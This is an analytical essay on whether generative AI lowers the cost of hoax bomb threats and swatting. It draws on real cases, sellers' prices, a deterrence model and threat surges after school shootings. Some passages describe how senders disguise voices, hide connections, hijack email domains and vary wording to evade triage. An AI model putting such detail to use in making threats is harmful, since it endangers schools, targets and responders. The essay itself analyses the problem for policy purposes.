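# Does AI change the economics of hoax threats that were already nearly free?

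## What is a hoax threat, and who pays for it?

A hoax threat is a message that falsely claims there is an imminent danger, such as a bomb in a school or a gunman on a campus, in order to cause fear or force a response. In *What is swatting and is it getting worse?*, the school-shooting researcher David Riedman dates false emergency calls of this kind to the 1970s. Email and internet calling brought the price of sending such a message close to zero before generative AI (software that produces text, speech, images or video on request) came into wide use. If a threatening email is already free, it is unclear what AI could still save the sender, despite the warning that it will make hoax threats cheaper.

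Swatting is a kind of hoax threat in which someone falsely reports an emergency to draw armed police to a chosen place. It is named after the Special Weapons and Tactics (SWAT) teams of American police forces. An FBI public notice of August 2026 uses the word more broadly, to cover hoax calls to public places and private homes as well as to emergency services, and it includes false bomb threats. In *Swatting*, the emergency manager Michael Prasad (2024) distinguishes a bomb threat, which announces an attack to come, from a swatting call, which reports one supposedly under way. The difference matters because a school that receives a threatening email has some time to confer with the police, while a dispatcher who hears of a shooting in progress has only seconds to respond.

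### Three aims

Many senders want to cause disruption. In September 2024, false rumours spread about Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, and a wave of bomb and shooting threats followed. Within about a week, investigators had responded to 33 threats, all of them hoaxes according to the state's governor, Mike DeWine (Ideastream Public Media, *State troopers to patrol Springfield schools, DeWine again denounces Haitian rumors*, 2024). The base rate, which is the share of threats that turn out to be real, was therefore zero among those 33. According to the FBI, swatters used to target mainly individuals they disliked, but now also target schools, hospitals, places of worship and transport hubs to stop them operating or to spread general fear.

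Harassment targets a person. Campus Safety Magazine's *School Swatting Threats* (2024) recounts the case of a Milwaukee couple who have had police sent to their home more than 40 times, sometimes with guns pointed at their heads, after the husband said on Twitter in 2018 that he had never found a certain comedian funny. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022), a paper on false reporting in general, formalizes the distinction by separating "weaponized" reports, with which one private person tries to hurt another, from "poison" reports, which damage the receiving system's ability to tell true reports from false ones. Many bomb threats together can act as poison even if none of them convinces anyone for long.

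Other hoaxes are used for extortion. On 1 April 2026 a caller, apparently using a voice-modulating device, told staff at Burbank High School in California that there were explosives on campus and demanded money, according to Burbank PD's *False Bomb Threat at Burbank High School* (2026). Some extortionists want something other than money. PolitiFact describes a false murder report that people made to press a man into giving up his Twitter handle. Extortion takes more work than shutting a school for a morning, because the extortionist has to make a demand and find a way to collect.

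The aims can mix, and sometimes the person who wants the disruption pays someone else to cause it.

### One threat, from sending to all-clear

London Police Service's *BOMB THREAT 26-17969* (2026) describes a routine case in London, Ontario, in which the sender's work ended with an email and the police and school board had to respond. Someone emailed a bomb threat to a school in the west of the city during the night before 25 February 2026. The police learned of it shortly after 7 a.m. and sent officers to Oakridge Secondary School, which the school board closed while they were there. Officers searched the building inside and out with the help of the force's dog unit, found nothing suspicious, and continued looking for the source of the email.

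The production cost of a hoax is the money, time and skill the sender puts into writing the threat, sending it and hiding. Writing takes minutes, and the same text can be sent to any number of targets. More than 300 schools in Northern Ireland reported an identical email on 11 November 2026, according to 4ni's *Police Treat School Threat Emails As Hoax* (2026). Sending costs nothing. Hiding takes some care, though less than it once did. The interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg wrote, in a reply printed as the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Bomben- und Amokdrohungen an Stuttgarter Bildungseinrichtungen* (2025), that advancing technology gives senders more and more ways to disguise themselves, by email or through prank-call apps. Many callers use internet telephony (VoIP), often from numbers that are hard to tie to a person or place.

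Online groups sell swatting as a service, and a "school closure" can cost a client about $50 to $75 in cryptocurrency, according to the *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). The Public Safety Threat Alliance, an American information-sharing body for emergency services, produced the report with APCO, an association of people who work in emergency communications. The fee has to leave the seller a profit, so a person who makes the threat without hiring anyone presumably spends less.

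### What the receivers spend

People other than the one making the threat bear nearly all the remaining costs. In Journal-News' *School threats*, the school-security consultant Ken Trump itemized the costs of one case. Two 14-year-old boys in Brookville, Pennsylvania, were accused of making a series of bomb threats to their school and faced possible restitution of $25,000 to $35,000. That sum covered 3,000 lost school lunches, $2,400 for a team of bomb-sniffing dogs, and 50 hours of overtime for the police and other agencies.

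Lost teaching is harder to price, and it can continue after the search ends. A teenager in the United Kingdom phoned Dickinson High School in Texas with a false story about someone in a bathroom with a gun. A district official told KHOU that nearly half the students stayed away the next day, at a school where attendance is usually 90 per cent. Daniel Flannery, a violence-prevention researcher, told PolitiFact that fear lingers too, especially in people who have been through something similar. An armed response can also kill someone. In 2017 a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead Andrew Finch, aged 28, while answering a swatting call. Campus Safety Magazine reports that the city later paid $5 million to settle the lawsuit.

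A hoax can also harm people who never hear about it. Officers searching a school may have further to travel when a real call comes in. *Over reliant and underprepared* (2026), a study of how emergency services cope with technical disruption, makes this point about swatting in particular.

Whether diverted time counts as a cost depends partly on the accounting. When Ohio posted state troopers in Springfield's schools, KION reported, the governor's press secretary said this would probably not be an extra expense because the troopers would have been working and drawing pay anyway. A Wisconsin court did count lost time as a loss after a bomb scare emptied a school district's property for four and a half hours. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Restitution* (2009), the court held that the culprit owed restitution because the district had paid its employees and received no work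 from them. The press secretary is right for a budget office's purposes, but the court's reasoning is the better guide to what a hoax takes from the public, because the troopers could have been doing something else.

### Putting a number on it

The best-documented figure comes from Thunder Bay, Ontario, where anonymous threats repeatedly shut Hammarskjold High School in early 2019. The police chief told the force's oversight board that the investigations had cost 203,000 Canadian dollars. That total covered regular wages, benefits, overtime and vehicle expenses for the patrol, intelligence and criminal investigation branches between February and April. It excluded what the provincial and federal police spent on helping, according to *Hammarskjold threats cost Thunder Bay Police more than $200,000* (Rinne, 2019). The listed expenses also did not include the school's own losses. By 11 April,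 police were dealing with the eleventh threat of that school year. If all eleven came between February and April, the police spent an average of a little over $18,000 per threat.

Other estimates are both lower and higher. A false report of an active shooter at Lakeland Community College in Ohio occupied more than 35 police officers, sergeants and dispatchers, plus a fire chief, at a total cost of $4,601.37 before the investigation, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *False Threat at Lakeland Community College Costs Police Over $4K*. Lauren Shapiro, an academic who has researched swatting, puts a typical incident at $15,000 to $25,000. In a project with The Economist, Riedman estimated at least $100,000 for each school swatting, including the SWAT call-out, off-duty officers called in, and the outside agencies that search the school for hours afterwards. Campus Safety Magazine gives both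 estimates. Riedman puts the cost of the police response alone at about $82.3 million for all of 2023, which he calls a rough minimum.

These numbers differ partly because they measure different events. An emailed bomb threat may bring a few patrol cars and a dog, while a convincing report of a massacre can bring every officer in the county. The numbers also count different people's losses. When a single emailed threat closed all of Los Angeles's public schools in December 2015, the school district put its loss at about $29 million, and the state superintendent's office thought it might be nearer $50 million. *Here's How Much Closing Schools for a Terror Threat Cost L.A.* (Chan, 2015) reports both sums, which are estimates of the state funding the district stood to lose because pupils were absent. They exclude police overtime and wages lost by parents who stayed home.

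Averages are therefore only a rough guide to what a hoax costs. The interior ministry of the German state of Thuringia declined to give a cost per incident because the police fit their response to each case. In the same reply, *Bombendrohungen an Schulen in Thüringen* (Thüringer Ministerium für Inneres, 2025), the ministry said that fewer than half of the bomb threats to the state's schools led to an evacuation. A hoax can thus fail, and its trigger probability is the chance that it causes the disruption its sender wants.

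Even the smallest of these figures, the Lakeland bill, is about sixty times the $75 that a client might pay for a school closure, and Riedman's minimum is more than a thousand times that price.

### The two positions

Sceptics hold that production cost never limited the number of hoaxes, so lowering it further changes little. In November 2024, three American security agencies described hoax threats as "low-cost, low-risk tactics" that were not new, in the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Evaluating and Responding to Violent Extremist Hoax Threats* (2024). Most swatting hoaxes, Riedman writes, are a single call, often to a front desk or a non-emergency number, yet they have sent officers with rifles running into schools. A better-written email also gains its sender nothing if the school would have closed anyway. Riedman reports that the problem in American schools mostly faded after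 police arrested several serial senders (people or groups each responsible for many hoaxes), one of whom had made hundreds of calls. The arrests did not make phone calls more expensive. On this account, the number of hoaxes depends on how many people want to cause trouble, how large a reaction they can expect, and deterrence, meaning the restraint that comes from the expected likelihood and severity of punishment.

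Those who expect AI to matter can accept that sending a hoax threat was always free, but they argue that making one that stands up to a second look took effort. Responders rely on triage, the quick sorting of threats by how credible they look and how large a response they need, and much of triage depends on spotting clumsy hoaxes. The FBI tells people to listen for mispronounced street names, vague details and callers who seem to be reading from a script, and the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team suggests checking whether many targets have received the same wording. A language model can write a different message for every school, which can get past filters that look for repeats. It can also help with personalization, which means fitting a message to its target with true details such as names, places and relationships. The Public Safety Threat Alliance warns that swatters who work such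 details into a call can persuade a call-taker that they are at the scene. AI can also supply fabricated evidence, meaning synthetic or altered audio, images or video offered as proof that a threat is real. Prasad points out that a caller can now have an untraceable artificial voice for free and a realistic video with a few more clicks, and that a dispatcher cannot easily dismiss either. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, listeners took AI-generated voices for real speakers 80 per cent of the time. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of the harms of speech generators, argues that they give swatters anonymity and let them strike more often. If synthetic voices make attribution harder (identifying whoever is behind a message well enough to act against them), they also weaken the deterrence that the sceptics' own account relies on.

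## How cheap were hoaxes before generative AI?

The sceptics' argument depends on hoax threats having cost so little before generative AI that price deterred nobody. Four large campaigns between 2016 and 2022 are a fair test of this claim. Their senders used bulk email, recorded phone calls and live phone calls, which did not all cost the same.

### Bulk email

On 13 December 2018, schools, offices and newsrooms across the United States received emails saying that someone had hidden a bomb in the building and would set it off unless the recipient paid $20,000 in bitcoin by the end of the working day. The same group had apparently been sending "sextortion" emails since July, threatening to publish a sexual video of the recipient (usually one that did not exist) unless he or she paid. *Recent Bomb Threat Extortion (Bombstortion) Spam* (2018) noted the same day that the bomb emails reused the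 format and payment instructions and changed only the story. MPR News' *Authorities* (2018) compared their choppy English to the Nigerian prince scam.

Getting the emails delivered took more ingenuity. Spam filters are more likely to block email from web domains with no history, so the group took over about 4,000 established ones, many of them left idle by large companies. KrebsOnSecurity (2019), a computer-security news site, traced the takeovers to a weakness at the domain registrar GoDaddy that anyone with a free account could exploit.

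Spammers without such a trick can pay someone else to send their emails. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) quotes an earlier estimate of $100 to $500 per million emails, or between a hundredth and a twentieth of a cent each. The sender still has to find addresses and get past the filters, but those are startup costs, and one more message adds almost nothing to them.

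The bomb threat emails shut dozens of schools, businesses and government buildings, according to KrebsOnSecurity, but they failed as extortion. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found 17 bitcoin addresses linked to the emails. Only two had received money, and each transaction was for less than a dollar. Within about a day, the senders had switched to threatening to throw acid at individual recipients.

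### Recorded calls

Recorded calls were nearly as easy to multiply. *Bomb Incidents in Schools* (Klinger and Klinger, 2016) used news reports to count 1,267 bomb threats to American schools in the 2015–16 school year, about twice as many as three years earlier. Among calls that the reports clearly identified as human or automated, half were automated over the full year, compared with about an eighth in the autumn.

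According to *Bomb and shooting threats target dozens of schools across U.S.* (Kearney, 2016), a robotic voice phoned schools in New Jersey on 19 January 2016, at least 26 schools in the state received threats, and schools in at least six other states reported threats the same day. Klinger and Klinger counted 68 threats to 53 schools in 18 states for 23 May. *Automated Bomb Threats Target Dozens of Schools Across Country* (Campus Safety, 2016) reports that at least 21 schools in the United Kingdom received threats at around the same time, though the authorities had not said whether the two waves were related. Several groups may therefore have made the year's calls.

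Making a hoax threat probably took little effort, just a message, a list of school phone numbers and software to dial them. A group calling itself Evacuation Squad, which claimed responsibility for school threats in several countries, advertised a bomb threat to a school for $5 and one to a major sporting event for $50. The Newport Buzz's *Hacker Group Claims Responsibility For School Bomb Threats All Around The World* reproduces the offer.

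Schools did not all react the same way. Klinger and Klinger found that they evacuated in 79 per cent of cases that year, counting bomb threats of every kind. But when recorded calls reached seven high schools in northern Virginia one Friday in March, three evacuated, while Fairfax County's public schools held normal classes, according to TheBlaze's *Seven Virginia Schools Face Robocall Bomb Threats*.

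### Live calls

Phoning in person takes more of the sender's time. In 2018 a court in Tel Aviv sentenced a young man, named in American indictments as Michael Kadar, to ten years in prison for about 2,000 hoax threats he made by phone and email in 2016 and 2017. The threats forced Jewish community centres in the United States to evacuate. He also made 142 calls to airports and airlines, after which planes made emergency landings and air forces scrambled fighters, according to The Algemeiner's *US-Israeli Man Sentenced in Israel Over Global Bomb Threats* (2018).

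American authorities attributed 245 calls to Kadar between January and March 2017, or only three or four a day, mostly to community centres and schools, the Associated Press reported. Much of his effort seems to have gone into hiding his identity and location. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S./Israeli Man Charged in Connection with Threats to Jewish Community Centers* lists voice alteration, proxy internet addresses, virtual currencies and false caller ID among the methods he allegedly used. Israeli prosecutors said he also used a powerful antenna to reach distant wireless networks from his parents' fifth-floor flat, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Young Israeli Jailed for Selling Bomb Threats for Bitcoin*. The American charges were still unproven in June 2026, when Kadar appeared in a Florida court after his extradition from Norway, according to the department's *U.S.–Israeli Citizen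 Extradited from Norway Is Arraigned in Orlando on Indictment*.

NPR's *Those fake active shooter calls to schools?* analysed the logs of one hoax caller's internet phone number from 12 March to 21 April 2022. The number came from TextNow, a free or low-cost calling service on which NPR's own reporters set up a new number in less than a minute. The caller made more than three-quarters of the outgoing calls on three days, spending six to eight hours each day dialling what looks like a prepared list, sometimes with only four seconds between hanging up and dialling again. The caller reached 125 places on those days, and on 21 April alone called 80, in Louisiana, Arizona and New Mexico.

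In one of that day's calls, a man told the sheriff's office in Bossier Parish, Louisiana, that there was a suspicious backpack in a classroom at Benton High School. He said he was a student, but he sounded like a grown man with a North African accent. The school evacuated anyway, and a search found no bomb.

Similar calls continued after the summer. NPR found local reports of false calls about 182 schools in 28 states between 13 September and 21 October, and thought several recordings sounded much like the spring caller in voice, accent and story. The Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, reported that in November someone used a single TextNow number for school-shooting hoaxes in at least six states, targeting more than ten schools in Maine alone.

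Calling eighty places in six to eight hours works out to about one every five minutes. If the caller's time was worth $15 an hour, each place cost a little over a dollar. That is very little money, though it is thousands of times the price of a bulk email.

### Why anyone paid $75

Sellers of swatting commonly ask $50 to $75, which needs explaining if a hoax call takes about a dollar's worth of someone's time. The figure is not new. Alan Filion, a Californian teenager whom a federal judge later sentenced to four years in prison for making threats, asked $75 to shut a school with a false bomb or shooting threat, $50 to send police in force to someone's home and $40 to report a fake gas leak. The Spokesman-Review's *California teen who made threats against hundreds of schools, including Central Valley* takes these prices from court records. According to the Israeli judge, Kadar charged $40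 for a phone threat to a house and $80 for one to a school.

Other sellers charged less. Tyler Barriss, who made the 2017 call that led to Andrew Finch's death in Wichita, asked about $10 per swat, according to The Week. In 2025 a group called Purgatory was charging $95 for calls, up from as little as $20, IBTimes UK reported, citing Wired. These are advertised prices from dishonest sellers in a small market, so they prove little about trends, but they give no sign that cheap synthetic voices have lowered the price of a hoax call that closes a school.

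A buyer who wanted only to send a threat could have emailed one for free. Buyers paid partly for skill, since the seller knew how to disguise a voice, hide a connection and keep a dispatcher believing the story. They also paid for the seller's willingness to make the call, because many people who would happily see a school close could not bring themselves to phone the police and describe a massacre. Using a seller gave the buyer some protection too, because police who traced the call would find the seller first.

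Kadar's other prices support this reading. He charged $500 for a call threatening a plane, more than twelve times his price for a house. One call need not take much longer than the other, so the extra $460 had little to do with production cost. It presumably reflected the greater disruption and the harder search for the caller. The Associated Press reported that court documents also link Kadar to an online listing that offered emailed bomb threats to schools for $30, with a surcharge for framing someone else. Evacuation Squad also advertised framing.

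An emailed school threat cost $30 and a phoned one cost $80. The $50 difference is the closest available estimate of what sellers charged for speaking a threat instead of writing it. The estimate is rough because the two prices may date from different months, and phoned threats may have cost more because they were more likely to work.

Some sellers also enjoyed the work, which would have kept prices down. Filion wrote in January 2023 that he used to swat for the power trip and now did it "for money and the power trip". Barriss was sentenced to 20 years in prison for a service he sold for about $10, so he either badly misjudged the risk or was getting something besides the fee.

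### What was left for AI to make cheaper

AI can save the sender of a bulk email campaign some writing, but the writing was already a small cost, paid once and spread over thousands of messages. The bomb emails of 2018 were written in bad English and still closed buildings. Senders could also vary the text without AI. Cisco Talos (2018) found that the sextortion group had once mistakenly sent a recipient its template, which was full of alternative phrases for its software to mix. AI might have persuaded more recipients by improving the prose, but it would have saved the sender almost no money.

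Each live call takes new effort, because someone has to stay on the line, answer unexpected questions, and keep the story straight. Prerecorded calls avoid that labour but can't respond, so a school secretary who asks where the bomb is gets no answer. Some live callers avoided questions too. DW's *Israeli teen convicted of bomb threats against Jews* (2018) quotes a recording of a call to a Jewish community centre in which the caller describes a bomb full of shrapnel and then finishes, "I think I told you enough. I must go."

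Before generative AI, a hoaxer could reach many places with a fixed message or fewer places with a real conversation. Synthetic speech alone did not remove that choice, because someone or something still has to supply the voice's answers. Motherboard linked swatting calls in 2023 to Torswats, Filion's online persona, whose recordings used a computer-generated voice. In June 2026, a garbled AI-generated voice read the same script to seven Vermont schools (Valley News, 2026), much like the robotic calls of 2016. The larger change would be a system that listens and replies on many lines at once.

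AI would save little money, about a dollar of labour per call. The saving in skill and nerve could matter more, because people who previously had to hire someone or settle for email could make live calls. The sceptics' premise that hoaxes were already nearly free is therefore almost exactly right for email and recorded calls. For live calls, it is right about money but leaves out the skill and nerve that buyers were also paying for.

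### The hoaxes nobody sent

Even so, senders made far fewer threats than they could have afforded. ATF, the federal bureau that tracks explosives, received reports of 1,536 bomb threats in the United States in 2016, 529 of them to schools, according to its *Bomb Threats Across the United States*. At bulk rates, sending that many emails would have cost less than a dollar. The count is certainly incomplete, since Klinger and Klinger found more than twice as many school threats in an overlapping period from news reports alone. Even if the true total was ten times higher, sending that many emails would have cost less than $10.

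Most people who threatened schools also did not use the cheapest way to reach many of them. Only 10 per cent of the threats in Klinger and Klinger's count came by email or social media, while 32 per cent came from inside the school, usually as a note, most often left in a toilet. A note also costs nothing, but it can close only one school.

The group behind the bitcoin bomb threats had the means to send many more. Between January and March 2019, it sent over a million sextortion emails to 29,000 people, an average of 38 each, according to Cisco Talos (2019). It could have sent bomb threats instead, but those had earned it almost nothing.

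Live callers also had time to spare. At the pace of 21 April 2022, one person with a free phone number could have made as many threats in 20 days as the federal count showed for the whole country in 2016. The caller whose logs NPR obtained used the phone number on only 10 of 40 days.

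## If sending costs nothing, what limits the number of hoaxes?

People who could have afforded to send millions of threats sent hundreds or none, so something other than price must have held them back. The sceptics argue that even a free message is not worth sending if the sender has little to gain or expects to be arrested.

### The sender's sum

The argument fits in a short formula. The expected payoff to the sender of one hoax is

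q·B − c − s·F

where q is the trigger probability, B is what the disruption is worth to the sender, c is the production cost, s is the chance that the police catch the sender, and F is what the punishment would cost them. Someone sends the hoax if the result is above zero. Most people would get nothing from emptying a school, so their B is zero or less, and no cut in c would change their minds.

The formula simplifies a theory of the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. This expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the satisfaction that a given sum brings. For someone indifferent to risk, U(Y)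 is Y, so the expression becomes Y − p·f. Replacing Y with q·B − c, p with s, and f with F gives the formula for hoaxes. Becker counts income as "monetary plus psychic", so the theory can cover a teenager who swats to feel powerful as well as one who does it for a fee.

Suppose closing a school is worth $100 to a sender, a threat has a 30 per cent chance of closing it, the police catch one sender in a hundred, and being caught is as bad for the sender as losing $2,000. These figures are invented. The expected gain is $30 and the expected punishment is $20, so sending the threat is worth $10 minus the production cost.

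| | Expected gain (q·B) | Production cost (c) | Expected punishment (s·F) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | 10 cents | $20 | $9.90 |
| Production cost falls to a tenth of a cent | $30 | 0.1 cents | $20 | $10.00 |
| Chance of being caught halves | $30 | 10 cents | $10 | $19.90 |
| Trigger probability doubles | $60 | 10 cents | $20 | $39.90 |

Making the hoax a hundred times cheaper raises the payoff by about 1 per cent. Halving the chance of being caught doubles the payoff, and doubling the trigger probability quadruples it. So the sceptic is right about c, at least for a sender like this one. If AI matters, it has to work mainly through q, s, or the number of people willing and able to send hoaxes.

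The exact multiples depend on the invented figures. If the police caught only one sender in a thousand, the expected punishment would be $2 and the payoff about $28. Halving the risk again would add only $1 to the payoff, but doubling the trigger probability would still roughly double it. So a sender who is already almost impossible to catch gains much more from a more convincing story than from better hiding.

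A cost of $2,000 might be about right for a pupil who faces a suspension and a bill, but it is far too low for anyone who risks prison. If a sender would pay $200,000 to avoid a sentence and the rest of the example is unchanged, he comes out ahead only if the chance of being caught is below about 1 in 6,700 per hoax. Some senders may believe their odds are that good, and others probably never do the calculation. In *A Surge of Violent School Threats Creates a Communication Crisis for Districts* (Blad, 2024), administrators and police officers say that some of the pupils behind threats, a few of them still in elementary school, may not understand the consequences. If a child expects no punishment, s·F is zero even when the law provides for one.

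In the simple formula, halving s has the same effect as halving F. Becker shows that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment, while people who dislike risk respond more to the change in punishment. People with judicial experience commonly say that offenders care more about the certainty of punishment than its severity. If that is true, Becker notes, offenders must on balance like risk, which seems plausible for a man who sold swatting calls for $10 each.

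### People for whom the cost was not small

A live caller who spends a dollar's worth of time on each call would gain about a ninth more if a machine did the talking. That increase is larger than an emailer could get, but still modest compared with the effect of q or s.

If someone cannot make the call and has to pay a seller $75 to do it, c is $75. With the other figures unchanged, the hoax then loses money even if nobody is ever caught. Software that let the buyer do without the seller would cut c to almost nothing and turn the loss into a small gain. This would add a new sender but barely change the payoff for people who could already make the call.

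However, the seller also helped hide who was behind the hoax. In the example, an amateur breaks even when the chance of being caught reaches 1.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the amateur expects to lose $70 on each hoax, however good the script. A tool that supplies a calm voice and a plausible story but leaves the caller's own phone number in the records would therefore help the police more than the caller, if the caller understands the risk. If not, the tool might increase both hoaxes and arrests.

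### Why a profitable hoax is not repeated forever

Senders eventually gain less from each further hoax. A school that has already closed for the day cannot close again, the thrill wears off, and a principal who has evacuated three times for nothing may not do so a fourth time. Becker's general theory assumes such diminishing gains for offences in general. Without that assumption, the formula implies that a thousand hoaxes are worth $10,000 to a sender who gains $10 from one, and that nobody with a positive payoff should ever stop.

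A sender who behaved as the theory supposes would therefore continue until the next hoax was worth no more than it cost. If the production cost fell from ten cents to a tenth of a cent, the sender would add only hoaxes whose expected value, after allowing for punishment, lay between those two amounts. The sender would hardly care about these hoaxes, perhaps because they almost never worked, but there could be many of them, and they could still waste their readers' time. But bulk email already cost less than a tenth of a cent per message before generative AI, so anyone who wanted to send such threats could have done so then.

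### One risk or ten thousand

So far, s has been the chance of being caught for a single hoax. For someone who sends many hoaxes, it matters a great deal whether that risk resets with each message.

If each hoax carries a separate 1 per cent risk of being caught, the chance of getting away with 100 of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of being caught is about 63 per cent. That chance passes one half at the 69th hoax, and by the thousandth being caught is practically certain. Separate risks of this size would strongly limit anyone who kept going.

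Michael Kadar, by contrast, made about 2,000 threats. A sender has a 50 per cent chance of lasting that long if the risk of being caught is roughly 1 in 2,900 per hoax. Kadar may have been exceptionally lucky as well as careful, since people become known for thousands of hoaxes only if nobody stops them early. Even so, his record does not fit a risk anywhere near 1 per cent.

Now suppose that software sends 10,000 threats in one burst from a hidden account, which the sender then discards. Investigators may have only one trail to follow. If the chance that it leads to the sender is 1 per cent, the expected punishment is $20 for the whole burst, or a fifth of a cent per message. Becker notes that his calculation of how many offences end in punishment applies when there are "a fairly large number of independent offenses", and 10,000 copies sent from one account are not independent.

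Prison sentences don't increase in proportion to the number of threats either. Kadar's ten-year sentence works out to less than two days per threat.

A burst can also make production cost matter again. Suppose, still with invented figures, that the 10,000 messages are so unconvincing that only ten cause a disruption, each worth $100 to the sender, for a total gain of $1,000. At ten cents a message, production also costs $1,000, and the $20 of expected punishment leaves the sender with a small loss. At a tenth of a cent, production costs $10 and the sender comes out $970 ahead. This also supports the sceptics on email, because sending 10,000 emails in bulk cost only $1 to $5 before AI. Live calls weaken their case. At one call every five minutes, 10,000 calls would take a person 833 hours, or about $12,500 of labour at $15 an hour. The calls could not be made in a burst, because the caller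 would need more than a hundred eight-hour days, during which investigators could collect evidence. A system that could hold many conversations at once would remove the labour and could finish before the police had traced the first call.

That argument is speculative and has at least two weaknesses. Ten thousand reports of shootings in one morning would soon look like a hoax, so q would fall as the burst grew. Large campaigns also attract better investigators, and their messages have clues in common. Most of the false school-shooting calls that NPR tracked in the autumn of 2022 came from fewer than a dozen phone numbers, according to THE Journal's *Reports* (2022). An FBI memo from that October described a single suspect. A federal agency that can compare scores of calls has much more evidence than a village police force with one anonymous call.

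The sender's risk therefore probably rises with the size of the campaign, though more slowly than if each message carried a separate risk. It is hard to say how much more slowly, and linking the messages to each other does not always help catch the sender. *Schools Respond to Surge of Threats After Georgia School Shooting* (Blad, 2024) reports that officials concluded in 2023 that many recent swatting calls came from the same person, probably outside the United States.

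### Surges after publicized attacks

The best evidence that motive matters more than cost is that threats multiply in the weeks after school shootings, even though sending one is no cheaper than before.

On 20 April 1999 two pupils murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado. Over the next 50 days, schools in Pennsylvania, more than a thousand miles away, reported 354 threats of violence. Kostinsky, Bixler and Kettl (2001) counted these threats day by day in *Threats of School Violence in Pennsylvania*, using reports from the state's emergency management agency. Fifty-six per cent came in the first ten days, and more than a third of the total came on days 8, 9 and 10. Schools reported about 40 threats a day on those three days, compared with roughly four a day over the last 40 days.

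School administrators estimated from memory that there had been only one or two threats a year before 1999. The later threats were counted while everyone was on the alert, so comparing the two figures may exaggerate the rise. The rise and fall within the 50 days is better evidence because all of those threats came from the same database.

The pattern after the shooting in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018 was similar. Klinger and Klinger's *30 days since Parkland* (2018) found an average of 59.4 threats and violent incidents per school day in American schools over the following month, compared with 13.2 earlier in the school year. Threats alone peaked at 107 on the seventh school day after the shooting and fell to 11 and 15 on the last two days of the count. The figures come from news reports, and journalists probably look harder for school threats after a massacre. Jessica Haddad and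 colleagues avoided that problem in a smaller study by using hospital records. They reviewed the children who came to one hospital's emergency psychiatric service in the six weeks before and after Parkland, and found that threats of mass violence at school made up a larger share of cases afterwards, according to Healio's *Threats of school violence increase after school shootings with heavy media attention* (2021).

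The Star's *Experts point to copycat behaviour, social media climate as reasons for rise* (2024) reports that the FBI's Houston office received 66 school-related threats in September 2024, after a shooting at Apalachee High School in Georgia. The office had received 13 in each of the two previous Septembers. Blad found that Hillsborough County in Florida received 260 reports through the state's anonymous system in little more than two weeks, compared with 275 in the entire previous school year. Kenneth Trump, a security consultant, told Blad that such spikes usually last a week or two.

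The surges in hoax threats in 1999, 2018 and 2024 all followed the same kind of event, and at least the first two faded while the cost of making a threat stayed the same. Generative AI was widely available only during the 2024 surge.

However, reports can rise without an increase in the number of people sending threats. Dewey Cornell, who studies school violence at the University of Virginia, told the Houston Chronicle (republished in The Star) that part of the increase after a shooting is imitation and part is greater sensitivity to behaviour that adults would otherwise have ignored. Sharing posts also inflates the count. One threat that disrupted schools in Prince George's County, Maryland, came from a user in Kansas City, and local pupils spread it because they were worried. Tips to Pennsylvania's anonymous reporting line about threats against schools rose by 82 per cent between the 2023–24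 and 2024–25 school years, and Chalkbeat (2026) reports that experts thought this might be a good thing. A rise in tips can mean that pupils are more willing to speak up. Some of the threats in these counts were also real, or at least came from someone with a weapon. Of more than 350 arrests after Columbine, at least 30 involved an actual bomb or weapon, according to Education Week (1999).

Motive alone may not drive a surge. Officials in 1999 also blamed what Education Week calls "hair-trigger responses by police and school administrators". A threat that a principal would have ignored in March could close the school in late April, so an attack raises the trigger probability, q, as well as the wish to cause trouble. The principal may be right to be more nervous. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) estimated that a mass killing with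 firearms makes another more likely for an average of 13 days. The surges therefore support the sceptics' claim that volume can change greatly without any change in c, but they don't show how much of the change comes from motive and how much from q.

They also do not prove that a fall in cost would have no effect, and one count suggests that it might have one. The consultancy National School Safety and Security Services (2015) found 812 violent threats to American schools between August and December 2014, 158 per cent more than in its study a year before, and 37 per cent of them came by social media, email, text message or other online means. New channels may have brought in new senders. But an anonymous app makes a threat both easier to send and harder to trace, so even if the channels were responsible for the rise, the count cannot show whether people were attracted by the convenience or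 by the lower risk of being caught.

A fad in the late summer of 2026 is harder to assign to either side. Children shared videos and images, some of them AI-generated, of a sinister Cat in the Hat lurking near schools and homes. Some posts named particular schools or pupils and included threats, according to *What to know about the viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend* (Braun-Silva, 2026). In Grand Junction, Colorado, police increased their presence at two schools and later arrested a 14-year-old boy. FOX 4's *Viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend sparks school safety concerns in Texas* reports that children elsewhere edited the clips to make the character seem near their own school, and that police across the country arrested more than ten juveniles.

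A sceptic could point out that children did much the same in 2024 with a photograph of guns and a list of schools, changing only the names. Imitation drove both fads, and copying a photograph takes almost no effort. But a monster on what looks like security-camera footage is more fun to pass on than a list. AI may have increased B by making the hoax itself more entertaining, and drawn in children who would never have phoned in a bomb threat.

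### The parallel with misinformation

Researchers have debated a similar question about false news. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown because falsehoods were already cheap to make and most go unread. In their view, the spread of falsehoods is limited by demand, which comes mainly from a small group of very active people who distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. They cite the fact that conspiracy theories are available online all over the world but are more popular in more corrupt countries. They argue that better quality would change little, because anyone who wanted a realistic fake picture could already use Photoshop. Personalized messages would still have to reach their targets, and they see the cost of reaching people, rather than the cost of writing the messages, as the main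 constraint.

The argument about supply applies well to hoaxes if "demand" means the sender's wish for disruption. Many people could threaten a school for free but don't, much as many falsehoods are available but go unread.

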